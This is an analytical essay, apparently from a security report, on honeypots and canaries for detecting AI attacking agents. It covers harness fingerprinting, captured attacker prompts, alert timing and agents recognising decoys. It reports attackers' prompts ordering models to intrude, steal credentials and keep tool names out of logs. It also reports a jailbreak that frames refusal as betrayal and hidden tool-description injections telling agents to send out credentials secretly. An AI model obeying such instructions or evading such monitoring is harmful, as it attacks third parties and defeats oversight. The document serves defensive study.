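*Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026) infers a model's family from the shell commands an attacking agent types on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it chose the right family in 98 percent of sessions. The sessions came from seven models, one per family, all given the same task in a single scenario that resembled a hacking competition exercise. The training and test sessions were collected under the same conditions.

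The result is encouraging because an intruder on a server has to type commands anyway, so the defender doesn't need a pretext to make it write. But with only one model per family, the test can't show whether *Trace* recognizes a family or just one model's habits in one exercise. The 98 percent also isn't comparable with the 36 to 54 percent for prose, where the classifier had to separate 15 models, some from the same developer, across seven tasks. *Trace* also doesn't try to identify the harness.

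Websites can use similar evidence. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used the actions and timings a site records to identify which of 14 models was operating a web browser. Those agents were doing harmless tasks, so the study is better evidence that models can be identified this way than that the method works against attackers.

### Identifying the harness

The harness has little influence on how an agent writes, so Pasquini and colleagues try to identify it from how the agent runs commands. They built a separate decoy that imitates a control server for a group of remote machines whose last software update failed, and it never asks the agent to identify itself.

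The decoy's log appears to leak three credentials, any of which gives access to the payout. Some harnesses hide secrets in a tool's output before the model reads it. Hermes Agent, for example, keeps the first six and last four characters of some keys and replaces the middle with an ellipsis. If the agent tries to log in with the shortened key, the decoy can detect that a harness altered it. The four harnesses in the test treat the three credentials differently.

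| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part access token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part access token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

Every harness leaves at least one credential intact, so the agent can always continue. If the agent sends back the three-part token intact, the only candidate harnesses are OpenCode and Claude Code.

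The decoy also measures how long the harness waits for a reply. When the agent asks to retry a failed update, the decoy holds the request open for 150 seconds without replying. The agent has no reason to expect a delay, so it usually leaves the harness's default time limit in place. Some harnesses kill a slow command, which closes the connection after a characteristic time. Others leave it running and let the model continue, so new requests arrive while the old one is still open. Pasquini and colleagues found these defaults by reading the source code of about twenty harnesses. One closes the request after 30 seconds, and another returns control to the model after 60.

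For the last measurement, the agent has to check several failed machines before it retries the update. A model often requests four of these checks in one step. Some harnesses run them at the same time, so the requests overlap at the decoy, while others wait for each answer before sending the next.

Each measurement leaves a set of possible harnesses, and the decoy keeps only those that appear in every set. In symbols, if *H*₁, *H*₂ and *H*₃ are the sets that fit the credential, the delay and the checks, the answer lies in

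*H*₁ ∩ *H*₂ ∩ *H*₃.

Suppose the token matches only OpenCode and Claude Code, and the delay matches only Claude Code and Hermes Agent. Claude Code is then the only harness that matches both. The sets of matching harnesses come from source code, so the decoy can identify a harness that has never attacked it.

Pasquini and colleagues wrote the rules before running the attacks, and the rules identified the correct harness in 92 percent of runs. The rate was 87 percent for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93 percent for OpenCode and 96 percent for Claude Code. The published percentages are consistent with six errors in 72 runs. Three of the errors occurred in sessions of four to six requests, which left too little evidence.

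In 44 percent of runs, the decoy had evidence that only the harness could have produced, and its answer was right every time. In another 47 percent, its answer was right but relied on signs that a model can also produce by itself, for example by setting its own time limit or running its checks one by one. In the remaining three errors, a model's choices misled the decoy. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the test can't separate their effects.

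Asking for the harness's name was slightly less accurate, at 85 percent on the A2A service and 81 percent on SSH, though the tests used different sets of runs. The physical evidence should also remain reliable if the agent is ordered to lie, since the order doesn't change how the harness handles a slow command. But an attacker can change the harness's settings or code, and a software update could change the defaults and leave the decoy's rules out of date.

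### The first real attackers

A small deployment of the Shibboleth services has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the decoy identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the test group. Pasquini and colleagues call such findings "sparse" and don't say how many attacks they recorded.

Since the defender had no template for DeepSeek-V4.1, the model's name must have come from a declaration. This is an advantage of asking, because a declaration can identify a model the defender has never seen. The proposed repair against false names would have discarded this name and picked the closest of the 15 known models. The defender also can't confirm the identification from the decoy's records, because in a real attack only the attacker knows which model it was running.

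### Taking the model's place

Writing style and timing can identify an agent's software, but they don't reveal its orders. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that an agent's behaviour might also indicate its intent, but they haven't tested this. Symantec, a security company, obtained an attacking agent's orders with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI model on the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the attackers tried to use the decoy as the agent's own model and sent it their entire working prompt.

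A decoy that poses as the agent's model receives everything the harness sends, including the operator's instructions and the list of tools, without having to ask for it. Attackers look for unprotected models to use because the owner pays the running costs and no provider can ban the attacker's account. Security companies call this theft LLMjacking.

Symantec captured the prompt in summer 2026 and published its findings on 21 October. In it, the operators told the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. They allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request also defined about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, exploiting common web software and controlling a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The operators' summary in the prompt mentioned only a handful of these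 tools, so Symantec learned more about the agent's abilities from the full list.

The prompt also misleadingly described reading passwords and configuration files as normal development work, and it cast the model as a fictional companion who would betray the operator by refusing. Like Claude in the espionage campaign that Anthropic described, this agent might have repeated its cover story in good faith to a decoy that questioned it. Symantec, however, could compare the story with the tools for breaking into other people's servers.

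Captured orders still don't prove that anyone carried them out. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy didn't run the attackers' tools, and Arab48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) adds that 100,000 steps was a design limit, not a count of actions. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the agent stole data and installed miners, but also that Symantec didn't say how many attackers there were or how many victims they compromised. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files.

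A day after the prompt arrived, a request from a different address asked the supposed model to decode a string, described only as a command to run. The string contained a script for installing a cryptocurrency miner, apparently written for servers that handle camera video. The decoy saved the script without running it. The stated task revealed almost nothing about the request's purpose, which Symantec learned by examining the string.

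Other companies have seen attackers use exposed models in this way. Sysdig observed an attacker using one to direct an automated hacking tool on 12 June 2026. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), the security company Zenity Labs detected three operators using exposed model servers between March and May. One sent a 140,000-character message that loaded an attack framework called Strix and directed it at a working French auction site. In the same message, the operator ordered the model to keep the tool's name out of any logs. A defender who receives a message like that can identify and warn the target without wondering whether the agent made it up.

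This kind of decoy works only on attackers who need to steal access to a model. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test already had access, so they had no reason to send their instructions to a stranger's server. An attacker who pays for a model or runs one privately has no reason to either. For those agents, a defender still has to rely on what they write, do and choose to answer.

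## What does the alert say, how early does it come, and when is it wrong?

A questioning decoy raises its alert when a visitor connects, before asking any questions, so the defender has to decide what to do while the agent is still working. The decoy adds any answers to the same record later.

### What the alert contains

Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* includes the complete code for a small decoy, so readers can see exactly what an alert can contain. As with Thinkst's MCP bait, the defender adds an entry to a coding agent's configuration file, here under the tempting name "vault". The decoy has one tool for reading secrets, which returns fake AWS credentials, and another for querying a database, which replies "Access denied. Incident logged."

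One visit can set off three alerts, one when the caller opens a session, one when it asks for the list of tools and one when it calls a tool. Each contains the caller's network address and its user agent, the name a program gives for itself. The last also contains the tool's name and the exact input. In Zeltser's sample alert, a caller with the user agent "claude-code/1.4.0" searched the database for users with "@admin" in their email addresses. As with DecoyOps's fake MCP server, the input itself shows what the caller wants.

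Zeltser treats a request for the tool list as exploration and a tool call as intent. Far fewer visitors get to the second stage. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a threat-feed entry, reports that about 1,000 sources reached an MCP decoy on the open internet between May and July 2026. Of these, 596 used the protocol and 24 exploited the server. Alerting on every source would have produced about 42 alerts for each one that attacked. The entry doesn't name the researchers or give the number of AI agents among the 24.

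A defender can grade an alert by how far the visitor went.

| What the decoy recorded | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A connection | Something at that address reached the decoy | Whether it was a script, a model or a person |
| A request for the list of tools | The caller's software speaks MCP | Whether a model is directing it |
| A reply that only a model would write | A language model is reading the decoy's text | Whose agent it is |
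| A stated task, or a tool call with specific input | What the visitor says it wants or tries to get | Whether the statement is true and whether anyone authorised it |
| Use of the fake credentials elsewhere | The visitor acted on what it took | Who is behind it |

A defender who learns that the visitor is a model still knows little about whether it is hostile, because a company's own coding agent would also write a fluent reply. Asking the agent about its task helps more, though it may not answer truthfully. The strongest sign of hostility is use of the fake credentials, since an authorised agent seldom has a reason to try a password it found on an unfamiliar server.

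A visitor can go through all these stages within minutes. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an attack on an MCP decoy run by Amazon Web Services. The visitor took 348 milliseconds to pick out the tool that gave away fake cloud credentials, and it tried them within ten seconds. It then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes and tried five ways of getting data out, changing its method after each failure.

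AWS has moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent, arguing that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something. The changes of method are better evidence than the speed, which is weak support because a script can be just as fast.

The intruder writes the text in an alert, so Zeltser advises cleaning it before passing it to other systems. This matters most if a company uses a language model to sort its alerts, since an agent's answer to the decoy could contain a prompt injection aimed at that model. Clubic reports that in August 2026 an intruder tried to load tool descriptions into another AWS decoy, with hidden instructions for any agent that connected to send credentials to an outside server and not show the message to its user. The intruder seemed only to be testing the method, but a defender's model reading the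 decoy's log would have received the same instructions.

### Tracebit's 951 attacks

In June 2026, Tracebit tested whether ordinary canaries raise an alert before an AI agent does damage. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) summarises the results of 951 attacks by ten models in a test AWS account. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights, which give control of the whole account. In 95.9 percent of runs, a canary alerted the defender before the attack succeeded, a median of eight minutes ahead of the agent's first critical action.

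Tracebit's July follow-up, *Context Bombs* (2026), describes the company's test range. The agents started with access keys for an account with few permissions and instructions to explore everything and do as much as they could without destroying anything, stealthily where possible. Tracebit had planted configuration mistakes that opened ten routes of attack. On one route, the agent could edit a policy to make itself an administrator. On another, it could overwrite a program that then ran with greater permissions.

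The 95.9 percent covers only some of the 951 runs. Brucato's summary can be read as applying it to all of them, but later applies it to "compromising runs", and Smith (2026), in *New Features*, applies it to agents that reached administrator rights. The narrower reading makes more sense, because if an agent never does anything critical, there is no lead to measure. Smith also puts the median time to the first canary contact at under two minutes.

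The number of runs is less clear. A footnote in Smith's post gives 599 scored runs across ten models and four conditions, or about 15 per combination, but doesn't explain why this differs from the 951. Groups this small can support an overall pattern but not fine comparisons between models.

Tracebit sells canaries, and it also built the range, placed the decoys and scored the attacks. It is open about its stake in the result, calling offensive AI agents "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit". In *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, it also says that its researchers used AI in the study and had to guard against answers skewed toward what they wanted to hear. No outside group appears to have repeated the test. The result is still plausible, because an agent that lists everything in an account will usually come across the decoys early. But none of the canaries asked questions, so the benchmark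 measures early contact with decoys and not what questioning adds.

Tracebit also told some agents that they might face deception. The rate of full compromise, which the July paper defines as administrator rights plus a lasting way back in, fell from 20 to 3 percent. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack* (2026) attributes the drop to suspicious agents having to second-guess every resource they consider. The agents may also have stopped sooner, and the compromise rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

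*Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) points out that defenders can't use this effect directly, because they don't write the attacker's prompt. They could post a warning inside the network, but the agent might treat a warning from its target differently than one from its operator. A warned agent may also avoid the canaries, so the defender would get fewer alerts.

### How much can a team do in eight minutes?

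The median lead in the warned runs was eight minutes, so a team that needs eight minutes to contain an intruder would be too late in about half of them. It would also be too late in the 4.1 percent of compromising runs with no warning beforehand.

Let *w* be the share of compromising runs with a warning, *r* the time the team needs, and *S*(*r*) the share of warned runs with a lead longer than *r*. The team is in time in

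*w* × *S*(*r*)

of compromising runs. At eight minutes this is 0.959 × 0.5, or 48 percent.

The calculation for other response times needs the full distribution of lead times. As a rough guide, the table below assumes that the share of runs leaving enough time to respond halves with every additional eight minutes of response time. Only the eight-minute row is based on Tracebit's figures, and the others follow from this assumption.

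| Time needed to contain the agent | In time, warned runs | In time, all compromising runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 84% | 81% |
| 5 minutes | 65% | 62% |
| 8 minutes | 50% | 48% |
| 15 minutes | 27% | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 7% | 7% |

Defenders need time to receive the alert, notice it, decide what to do and do it. *Honeypots for AI Agents* notes that a common type of fake AWS key depends on CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, and that the key's alerts lag by minutes. If the eight-minute lead starts when the agent touches the canary, a three-minute lag leaves five minutes for everything else. Cox calls even the full eight minutes "an uncomfortably short window".

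Newer models may leave less time to respond. In Tracebit's October study, 41 of 71 runs with only standard canaries reached an objective within five minutes of starting. A team that responded five minutes after the first alert would have been too late to stop any of those 41 runs from reaching an objective. Some of the objectives, such as reading protected data, are less serious than taking over the account, and Tracebit describes its five-minute results as exploratory.

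Real intruders have been about as fast. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) reports an attack that Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025, in which someone using a language model went from stolen test credentials to administrator rights in about eight minutes. If that attacker had touched a canary after two minutes, the defender would have had about six minutes to respond before the attacker gained those rights.

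A questioning decoy has to collect its answers within the same few minutes. If an agent names its next target one minute after connecting, the defender can still protect that system, provided software or someone on duty reads the answer immediately. An answer read half an hour later mainly helps the investigation afterwards.

### Blocking without waiting for a person

The obvious way to save time is to let software respond. Schoenhentz (2026) demonstrates this for Trapster, a company that makes honeypots, in *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*. He placed a Trapster honeypot in Game of Active Directory, a practice network that imitates a company's Windows accounts and machines and has many deliberate weaknesses, and then told Claude Code to gain control of the main domain.

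A short script checked the honeypot's log about once a second, took the source address from each alert and added it to a blocklist on the firewall. Claude Code began by scanning the network for machines and services, and the scan reached the honeypot. According to Trapster, the firewall blocked the agent's address on that first scan, with no human involved.

This was a single demonstration by a seller, in a network with no ordinary users. It shows that the components work together, but not how often the method would stop an attack. Firewall blocking can also miss traffic between machines on the same network segment, which can usually reach each other without going through the firewall.

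The larger risk is that the script blocks every address in the log. It doesn't check what the visitor did, and it has no list of machines that must stay connected. A company's own vulnerability scanner also starts by looking for machines and services, so the rule that stopped Claude Code would have blocked the scanner. An attacker who discovered the rule could connect to the honeypot from an important server to get that server blocked.

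A simple calculation shows when automatic blocking is worth that risk. Let *p* be the probability that the visitor is hostile, *B* the harm that blocking would prevent and *C* the cost of cutting off a legitimate machine. Blocking is the better choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a successful intrusion would do 100 units of harm and disconnecting a laptop by mistake would do 1. Blocking is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 1 percent, so one connection to a well-placed decoy may be enough. If the machine handles all the company's payments and disconnecting it by mistake would do 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 33 percent. For that machine, the software could wait for a tool call or an attempt to use the fake credentials, or cut off only part of the machine's access while someone checks.

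Blocking an address works much better inside a network than on the open internet. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an agent that probed the AI company Perplexity for two weeks in autumn 2026. Its operator rotated through about 290 proxy addresses and more than 40 disposable email accounts, so blocking any one of them would have achieved little. An intruder inside an office network can't switch addresses so freely and may have to break into another machine to get a new one.

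Even a successful block may not end the attack. The agent recorded 37 lines of attack as dead ends, and in later tasks it used 19 of them as starting points for something new. A defender who blocks a machine still has to find out how the intruder got in and whether it has other access.

### When the visitor is supposed to be there

Most false alarms from a decoy happen when something harmless contacts it. The company's own coding agents are an especially likely cause. Zeltser warns that an agent that reads its list of MCP servers will connect to the fake one in every session. If 50 developers each start two sessions a day, the decoy would get 100 harmless visits a day, and an analyst could easily overlook a visit from an intruder.

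Zeltser's solution for Claude Code is to put the fake server on the agent's list of disabled servers. This prevents routine connections, but an agent may still reach the server another way. In an example from Thinkst, which has its own MCP decoy, a user asked Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, to call one of the fake tools. Copilot had MCP disabled, so it wrote commands to contact the server directly, which set off the alert.

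Tracebit lets customers register their approved coding agents. It then tries to steer those agents away from canaries and labels alerts involving AI as sanctioned or unsanctioned. The labels can reduce noise, but approving a product doesn't mean approving everything someone does with it. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic described used Claude Code, one of the two products Tracebit's system recognised at launch. A "sanctioned" label should not be enough to dismiss an alert unless the account, machine and time also fit.

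A decoy that asks agents about their task could help here. If an agent replies that it is looking for the settings of a particular project, the security team can call the developer whose account it is using and ask whether they assigned that task. The developer's answer is the useful evidence, since an intruder's agent on the same laptop could give the same reply.

Vulnerability scanners cause a more predictable kind of false alarm, because they contact every address they can find on a schedule. The company could tell the decoy to ignore the scanner, but then the decoy would miss an intruder who took over the scanner. It is safer to record the contact and treat it as routine only if it comes at the expected time, matches the scanner's usual requests, and includes no answers to questions about objectives.

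During a penetration test, in which a company hires people to attack it, an alert is a sign that the decoy works. Tracebit says its canaries detected two of these tests at the game company Riot Games, the more recent one within minutes of its start. The security team still needs to find out quickly whether an attack is part of a test. It should ask whoever ordered the test, because an agent's claim to be testing security proves nothing, as the espionage campaign showed.

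Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false positives, but this is hardest to achieve on a developer's laptop, because keeping the company's own software away from the decoy takes continuous work there.

### Intruders who never touch the decoy

An intruder's chance of touching a decoy depends on how many decoys there are and how widely the intruder explores. Suppose a network has *N* machines, *d* of which are decoys, and an agent examines *k* of them at random. The chance that it touches at least one decoy is roughly

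1 − (1 − *d*/*N*)^*k*.

With one decoy among 1,000 machines, an agent that examines 50 has about a 5 percent chance of finding it. With 20 decoys, the chance is about 64 percent. Real agents don't choose at random, so an attractive name or a breadcrumb can improve the odds considerably. But an agent that already has the address and password of the database it wants may examine only one machine.

Tracebit told its agents to explore everything, which made contact with a decoy more likely, so the 95.9 percent figure is a poor estimate for an attacker who knows exactly what to take.

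Ordinary monitoring can miss agents too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, let several models attack a staging copy of its own research platform over two weeks. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, and one chained five steps to reach other users' data for less than £150 in model fees. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on another account's permissions.

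The basic system's zero and Tracebit's 95.9 percent aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. AISI used a different environment, models and goals, and it doesn't name the products or mention any decoys. But the case supports Mittelsteadt and colleagues' advice to use decoys as one layer among several. A fake account could have caught the agents' repeated attempts to assume credentials if they had tried that account too. If they had tried only real accounts, even a network full of canaries would have raised no alert, but the more advanced monitoring would still have detected the attempts.

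## Can attacking agents recognise such decoys?

Noticing a decoy, saying so and acting on it are separate abilities, so an agent that suspects one can keep quiet, mention it and carry on, or leave. A canary raises its alert at first contact, so an agent that becomes suspicious afterwards has already been detected. But a questioning decoy also needs the agent to stay and answer. An agent that leaves provides no answers, and one that stays without revealing its suspicion could deliberately give false ones.

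### Real and fake versions of 16 applications

Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyval*, measured how often agents identify decoys that imitate web applications. The team, mostly from ETH Zurich, Google and Google DeepMind, chose 16 small applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a login service. Each had a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password. For each application, the team built two kinds of decoy, one with a language model writing the replies and one with simple fixed rules, and two real versions, one secure and one with an exploitable flaw.

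The agents received a full description of the application's interface. They were told that the application might be a honeypot and that they should report this and end the visit if they believed it was. Two of the four agents ran in a simple harness the team had written. The others were Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Five inexpensive models took turns writing the decoy's replies, and each pairing of agent and decoy model ran five times on every application, for 80 runs per pairing.

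| Agent | Model | Model-driven decoys identified, average | Range across the five decoy models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 3–19% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 4–31% |
| Simple harness | Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 15–28% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 38–60% |

The overall average was 24 percent. Gemini 3 Flash identified decoys more than twice as often in Gemini CLI as in the simple harness.

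Vero and colleagues report that agents identified the rule-based decoys at "an overwhelming rate". They also tested Gemini CLI on decoys built with software from Trapster, whose honeypot set off the automatic firewall block in Schoenhentz's demonstration. Gemini CLI identified Trapster's rule-based decoy in 97 percent of runs and its model-driven one in 99 percent, so a model alone doesn't make a decoy convincing. The two Trapster decoys passed only 6 and 11 percent of the tests that checked whether they behaved like the application they imitated. Vero and colleagues had expected these low pass rates because Trapster didn't design its software to imitate custom applications closely.

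A decoy doesn't have to be a perfect copy, however. The one running on GPT 5.4 Nano passed 71 percent of the tests, and agents identified it in 21 percent of runs. The one running on Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 91 percent, but agents identified it in 30 percent of runs.

Agent Provocateur also relies on fixed replies, but the poor result for rule-based decoys may not apply to it. The agents in this experiment knew how each application should behave, and the simple decoys didn't match that behaviour. Agents would have no such expectations of a service that Thinkst invented.

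The 24 percent figure also combines all three abilities. An agent that suspected a decoy but kept attacking without saying so counted as fooled, so more than 24 percent may have noticed. But the instructions warned the agents about honeypots, and agents without a warning might notice less often.

### How often agents accuse a real service

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. In a separate test, Gemini CLI identified a decoy running on Gemini 3 Flash in 33 percent of runs, but it also called the real applications honeypots in 26 percent. These rates were 45 and 32 percent when it received only part of the interface description, and 34 and 28 percent when it received none.

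The base-rate rule that makes rare agents hard to detect works the same way for rare decoys. Suppose one service in 20 is a decoy and Gemini CLI judges them all at the rates of 33 and 26 percent. The share of its accusations that are correct is then

(0.05 × 0.33) / (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.26) ≈ 6 percent.

An attacker who picked a service at random would find a decoy 5 percent of the time, so the agent's judgement barely helps here. Even at the 97 percent detection rate for Trapster's rule-based decoy, only about 16 percent of the services the agent flagged as decoys would actually be decoys.

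Many of the false accusations probably came from runs against secure applications. With the full description, Gemini CLI broke into 86 percent of the vulnerable applications. If an agent never makes an accusation after breaking in, false accusations occurred in at most 14 percent of runs against vulnerable applications. If the overall rate of 26 percent also covers equal numbers of secure and vulnerable applications, false accusations occurred in at least 38 percent of runs against secure ones. Failing to break in may therefore make an agent more suspicious, even when the target is real.

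That could matter for a questioning decoy, which never provides the help it promises. Because its replies suggest progress, the agent may become suspicious only after answering several questions. Nobody has published a test of this.

### Decoys that try to interrogate the agent

Vero and colleagues came close to testing a questioning decoy. They added an instruction for the decoy's model to use prompt injection if a visitor appeared to be an AI agent, to make the agent reveal its provider, instructions, tools and, above all, the organisation behind it.

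This raised the average identification rate from 24 to 50 percent and cut the average visit from 78.5 requests to 49.1. The change was greatest when Gemini 3 Flash ran the decoy, with identification rising from 16 to 72 percent and the average visit falling from about 70 requests to 11. Vero and colleagues report that the injections often failed and only exposed the decoy.

Trying to question visitors also made the decoys less convincing. The Gemini 3 Flash decoy had passed 97 percent of the functional tests, but with the new instruction it passed only 23 percent, because it also answered harmless test requests with attempted injections. The agents may have reacted to broken replies as well as to the injections. The gate that Pasquini and colleagues built avoids both problems by making the question part of a working service.

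In another version, the decoy's model told suspected attackers that the application was secure. The rate at which agents identified the decoy rose to 45 percent, but the average visit also grew, to 102 requests. A defender can therefore collect more data from agents even while making them more likely to recognise the decoy eventually.

### Naming the trap and choosing it anyway

*Hacking the Hackers* (July 2026), a white paper from Horizon3, reports an experiment by the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. Horizon3 sells automated attack testing and wrote the paper for executives who buy security products. The paper's main finding is that models often recognise bait and choose it anyway.

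The researchers used Honeyquest, a test designed for human attackers. They showed 21 models from ten providers the same 174 snapshots of systems, such as file listings and web server logs. Some lines showed real weaknesses, some were bait and others were harmless. The models marked which lines they would attack and which they thought were traps. They collected 10,962 responses, or three per model for each snapshot.

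The models fell for the decoys in 78.5 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for 47 human attackers in an earlier study. Rates for individual models ranged from 61 to 92 percent. But the models were better than people at finding the real weaknesses, with 77.6 percent correct compared with 44 percent. They did worst with the most obvious decoys, choosing fake passwords and keys 83 to 100 percent of the time.

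When a model mentioned a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked one in 73.4 percent of cases and avoided it in only 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 percent of its reasoning and took the bait 73 percent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in only 10 percent but took the bait almost as often, at 68 percent.

Across the 21 models, the correlation between mentioning traps and taking the bait was 0.08. Horizon3 concludes that recognition is essentially useless for predicting whether a model will resist. But with only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

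The examples in *Hacking the Hackers* also raise doubts about how the researchers counted recognition. In one, a model calls a planted password file an obvious honeypot and marks it for attack, which is the behaviour Horizon3 describes. In another, a model considers that a line might be bait but decides it is worth probing. In a third, Kimi K2.5 correctly identifies two lines as decoys and then attacks a different one. In the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8 writes that nothing looks like deliberate bait and falls for a trap. Horizon3 doesn't explain its counting rule in the white paper, but if the researchers counted any mention of traps as recognition, the 73.4 percent would include cases like the last two.

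The test also recorded the models' stated choices rather than their behaviour during an attack. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered one fixed prompt in a single turn, with no tools or memory. A model risked nothing by marking a suspicious line, whereas touching a real canary can end an attack. The results show that models readily pick out bait as a target, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent would do after deciding that a service was a trap.

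The same limitation affects Horizon3's claim that decoys don't distract AI attackers. In the human study, bait reduced attacks on real weaknesses by 22 percent. The models showed no significant reduction, which Horizon3 attributes to an AI agent's ability to pursue the bait and the real weakness in parallel. But a model that marks lines on a list can choose both without spending extra time, while an agent with a limited budget may have to choose between them.

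### Does suspicion change the attack?

As hrbrmstr notes, Horizon3's results conflict with Tracebit's finding that agents warned about deception took over far fewer accounts. The possibility of a decoy appeared to change what agents did in Tracebit's test, while even naming a trap seldom changed what they did in Horizon3's.

Vero and colleagues also compared how often agents given the honeypot warning and agents told only to attack broke into the vulnerable applications. The warning had no consistent effect. Claude Code's success rate rose from 92.5 to 98.8 percent, while Gemini CLI's fell from 91.2 to 88.8 percent. Warned agents sometimes abandon real targets, but in this comparison the warning did little to reduce the attackers' success overall.

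Differences in the tasks could explain the results. Vero and colleagues gave each agent one application and a precise goal, so a suspicious agent only had to decide whether to continue. Tracebit's agents explored an account with hundreds of resources and could hesitate over each one. Like Tracebit's agents, an intruder that finds Agent Provocateur on a company network can easily go elsewhere. If it also needs the service less than it needs the credentials behind a gate, even mild suspicion might make it leave.

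Thinkst has published no figures on how often agents recognise Agent Provocateur. The closest evidence comes from Pasquini and colleagues, who checked nine gate runs for suspicion and found no objections. However, those runs tested a different service and are too few to rule out a substantial recognition rate.

### Why a questioning decoy is easy to fingerprint

Thinkst warns customers that attackers could fingerprint its questioning services because they don't imitate any existing product. The invented design means an agent has no real product to compare the replies with. But no real company service looks like Agent Provocateur, so attackers with an accurate description of it can avoid every match without losing real targets. A fake n8n installation is harder to avoid in this way because it resembles thousands of real ones, which an attacker would have to skip too.

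In the earlier calculation, most accusations were wrong because 19 of the 20 services were genuine and the agent often misjudged them. If a description never matches a genuine service, every match is a decoy, however rare decoys are.

Older honeypots have had the same problem. Bridges and colleagues describe a study in which researchers wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. The defenders had installed the software without changing those replies. Later studies found that customising Cowrie, the honeypot that Palisade modified, made it significantly harder to detect.

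A description of a decoy can help a language model detect it, as it can a conventional scanner. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19 percent without them. This suggests that a model may miss a decoy it could recognise if told what to look for.

A published design can also enter the training data of later models. Thinkst has described its service in an announcement and help pages, and Pasquini and colleagues have released the code for theirs. A model trained before September 2026 can't have learned about Agent Provocateur from Thinkst's announcement, but later models might. A model that has read about a decoy in training may still not recognise it during an attack, and nobody has measured how quickly questioning decoys become less effective this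 way. Some agents in the gate experiment recognised a published prompt injection, which suggests that agents could also learn to recognise published decoys, though developers train models specifically to resist prompt injections.

How much recognition harms the defender depends on whether the decoy is meant to raise an alert or to get answers from the agent. If an agent can recognise the service only by connecting to it, the alert still works and the defender loses only the answers. If a breadcrumb reveals that the service is a decoy, the agent may never connect, and the defender then loses the alert too. The wording of the breadcrumb therefore deserves as much attention as the service.

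### Generating new traps automatically

Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" because each use makes a technique better known. They propose continually producing new traps with the automated process they used to tune their decoys.

Claude Opus 5 designs a service and packages it in a container, an isolated unit of software that can run on almost any server. The same model then criticises the service's realism to remove obvious faults before the more expensive attacks begin. In each round, five models each attack the service three times, starting from a fresh machine each time. Pasquini and colleagues chose the five of their 15 models that were hardest to identify.

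Another agent acts as judge. It receives the recorded attacks without the attackers' names and tries to tell the models apart, which shows whether the service reveals their differences. The agent that revises the service uses the judge's report and interviews in which attackers say whether they suspected a honeypot. It also records general lessons in a memory for later designs.

The interviews are a weak point because they detect suspicion only when an agent admits to it. If a model notices the trap but doesn't say so, the design may pass as convincing and its fault may remain. Agents that noticed and left early would be easier to find because their records would be short, although agents can also stop early for other reasons.

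Pasquini and colleagues say the process was critical to producing their traps, but they don't report how suspicion changed from one round to the next. They also haven't published a test in which models learn about an old trap and then face its replacement. It is therefore unclear whether a new design restores the lost effect, or whether one designer's traps differ enough from one another.

### How much work renewal takes

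Each round of the process needs 15 attacks. If the new service also identifies models by their writing, the defender has to record known models attacking it, because the old templates came from a different service. With *R* rounds, *m* known models and *k* recordings of each, the total is

15*R* + *mk* attacks.

Ten rounds, followed by three recordings of each of 15 models, would take 195 attacks. In the Honeyval experiment, a typical run often cost less than a dollar in model fees, and each agent had a limit of $10. At that rate, the 195 attacks would cost under $195, or $1,950 if every one reached the limit. This estimate is rough because the models and services are different and the total leaves out the agents that design, judge and revise the trap.

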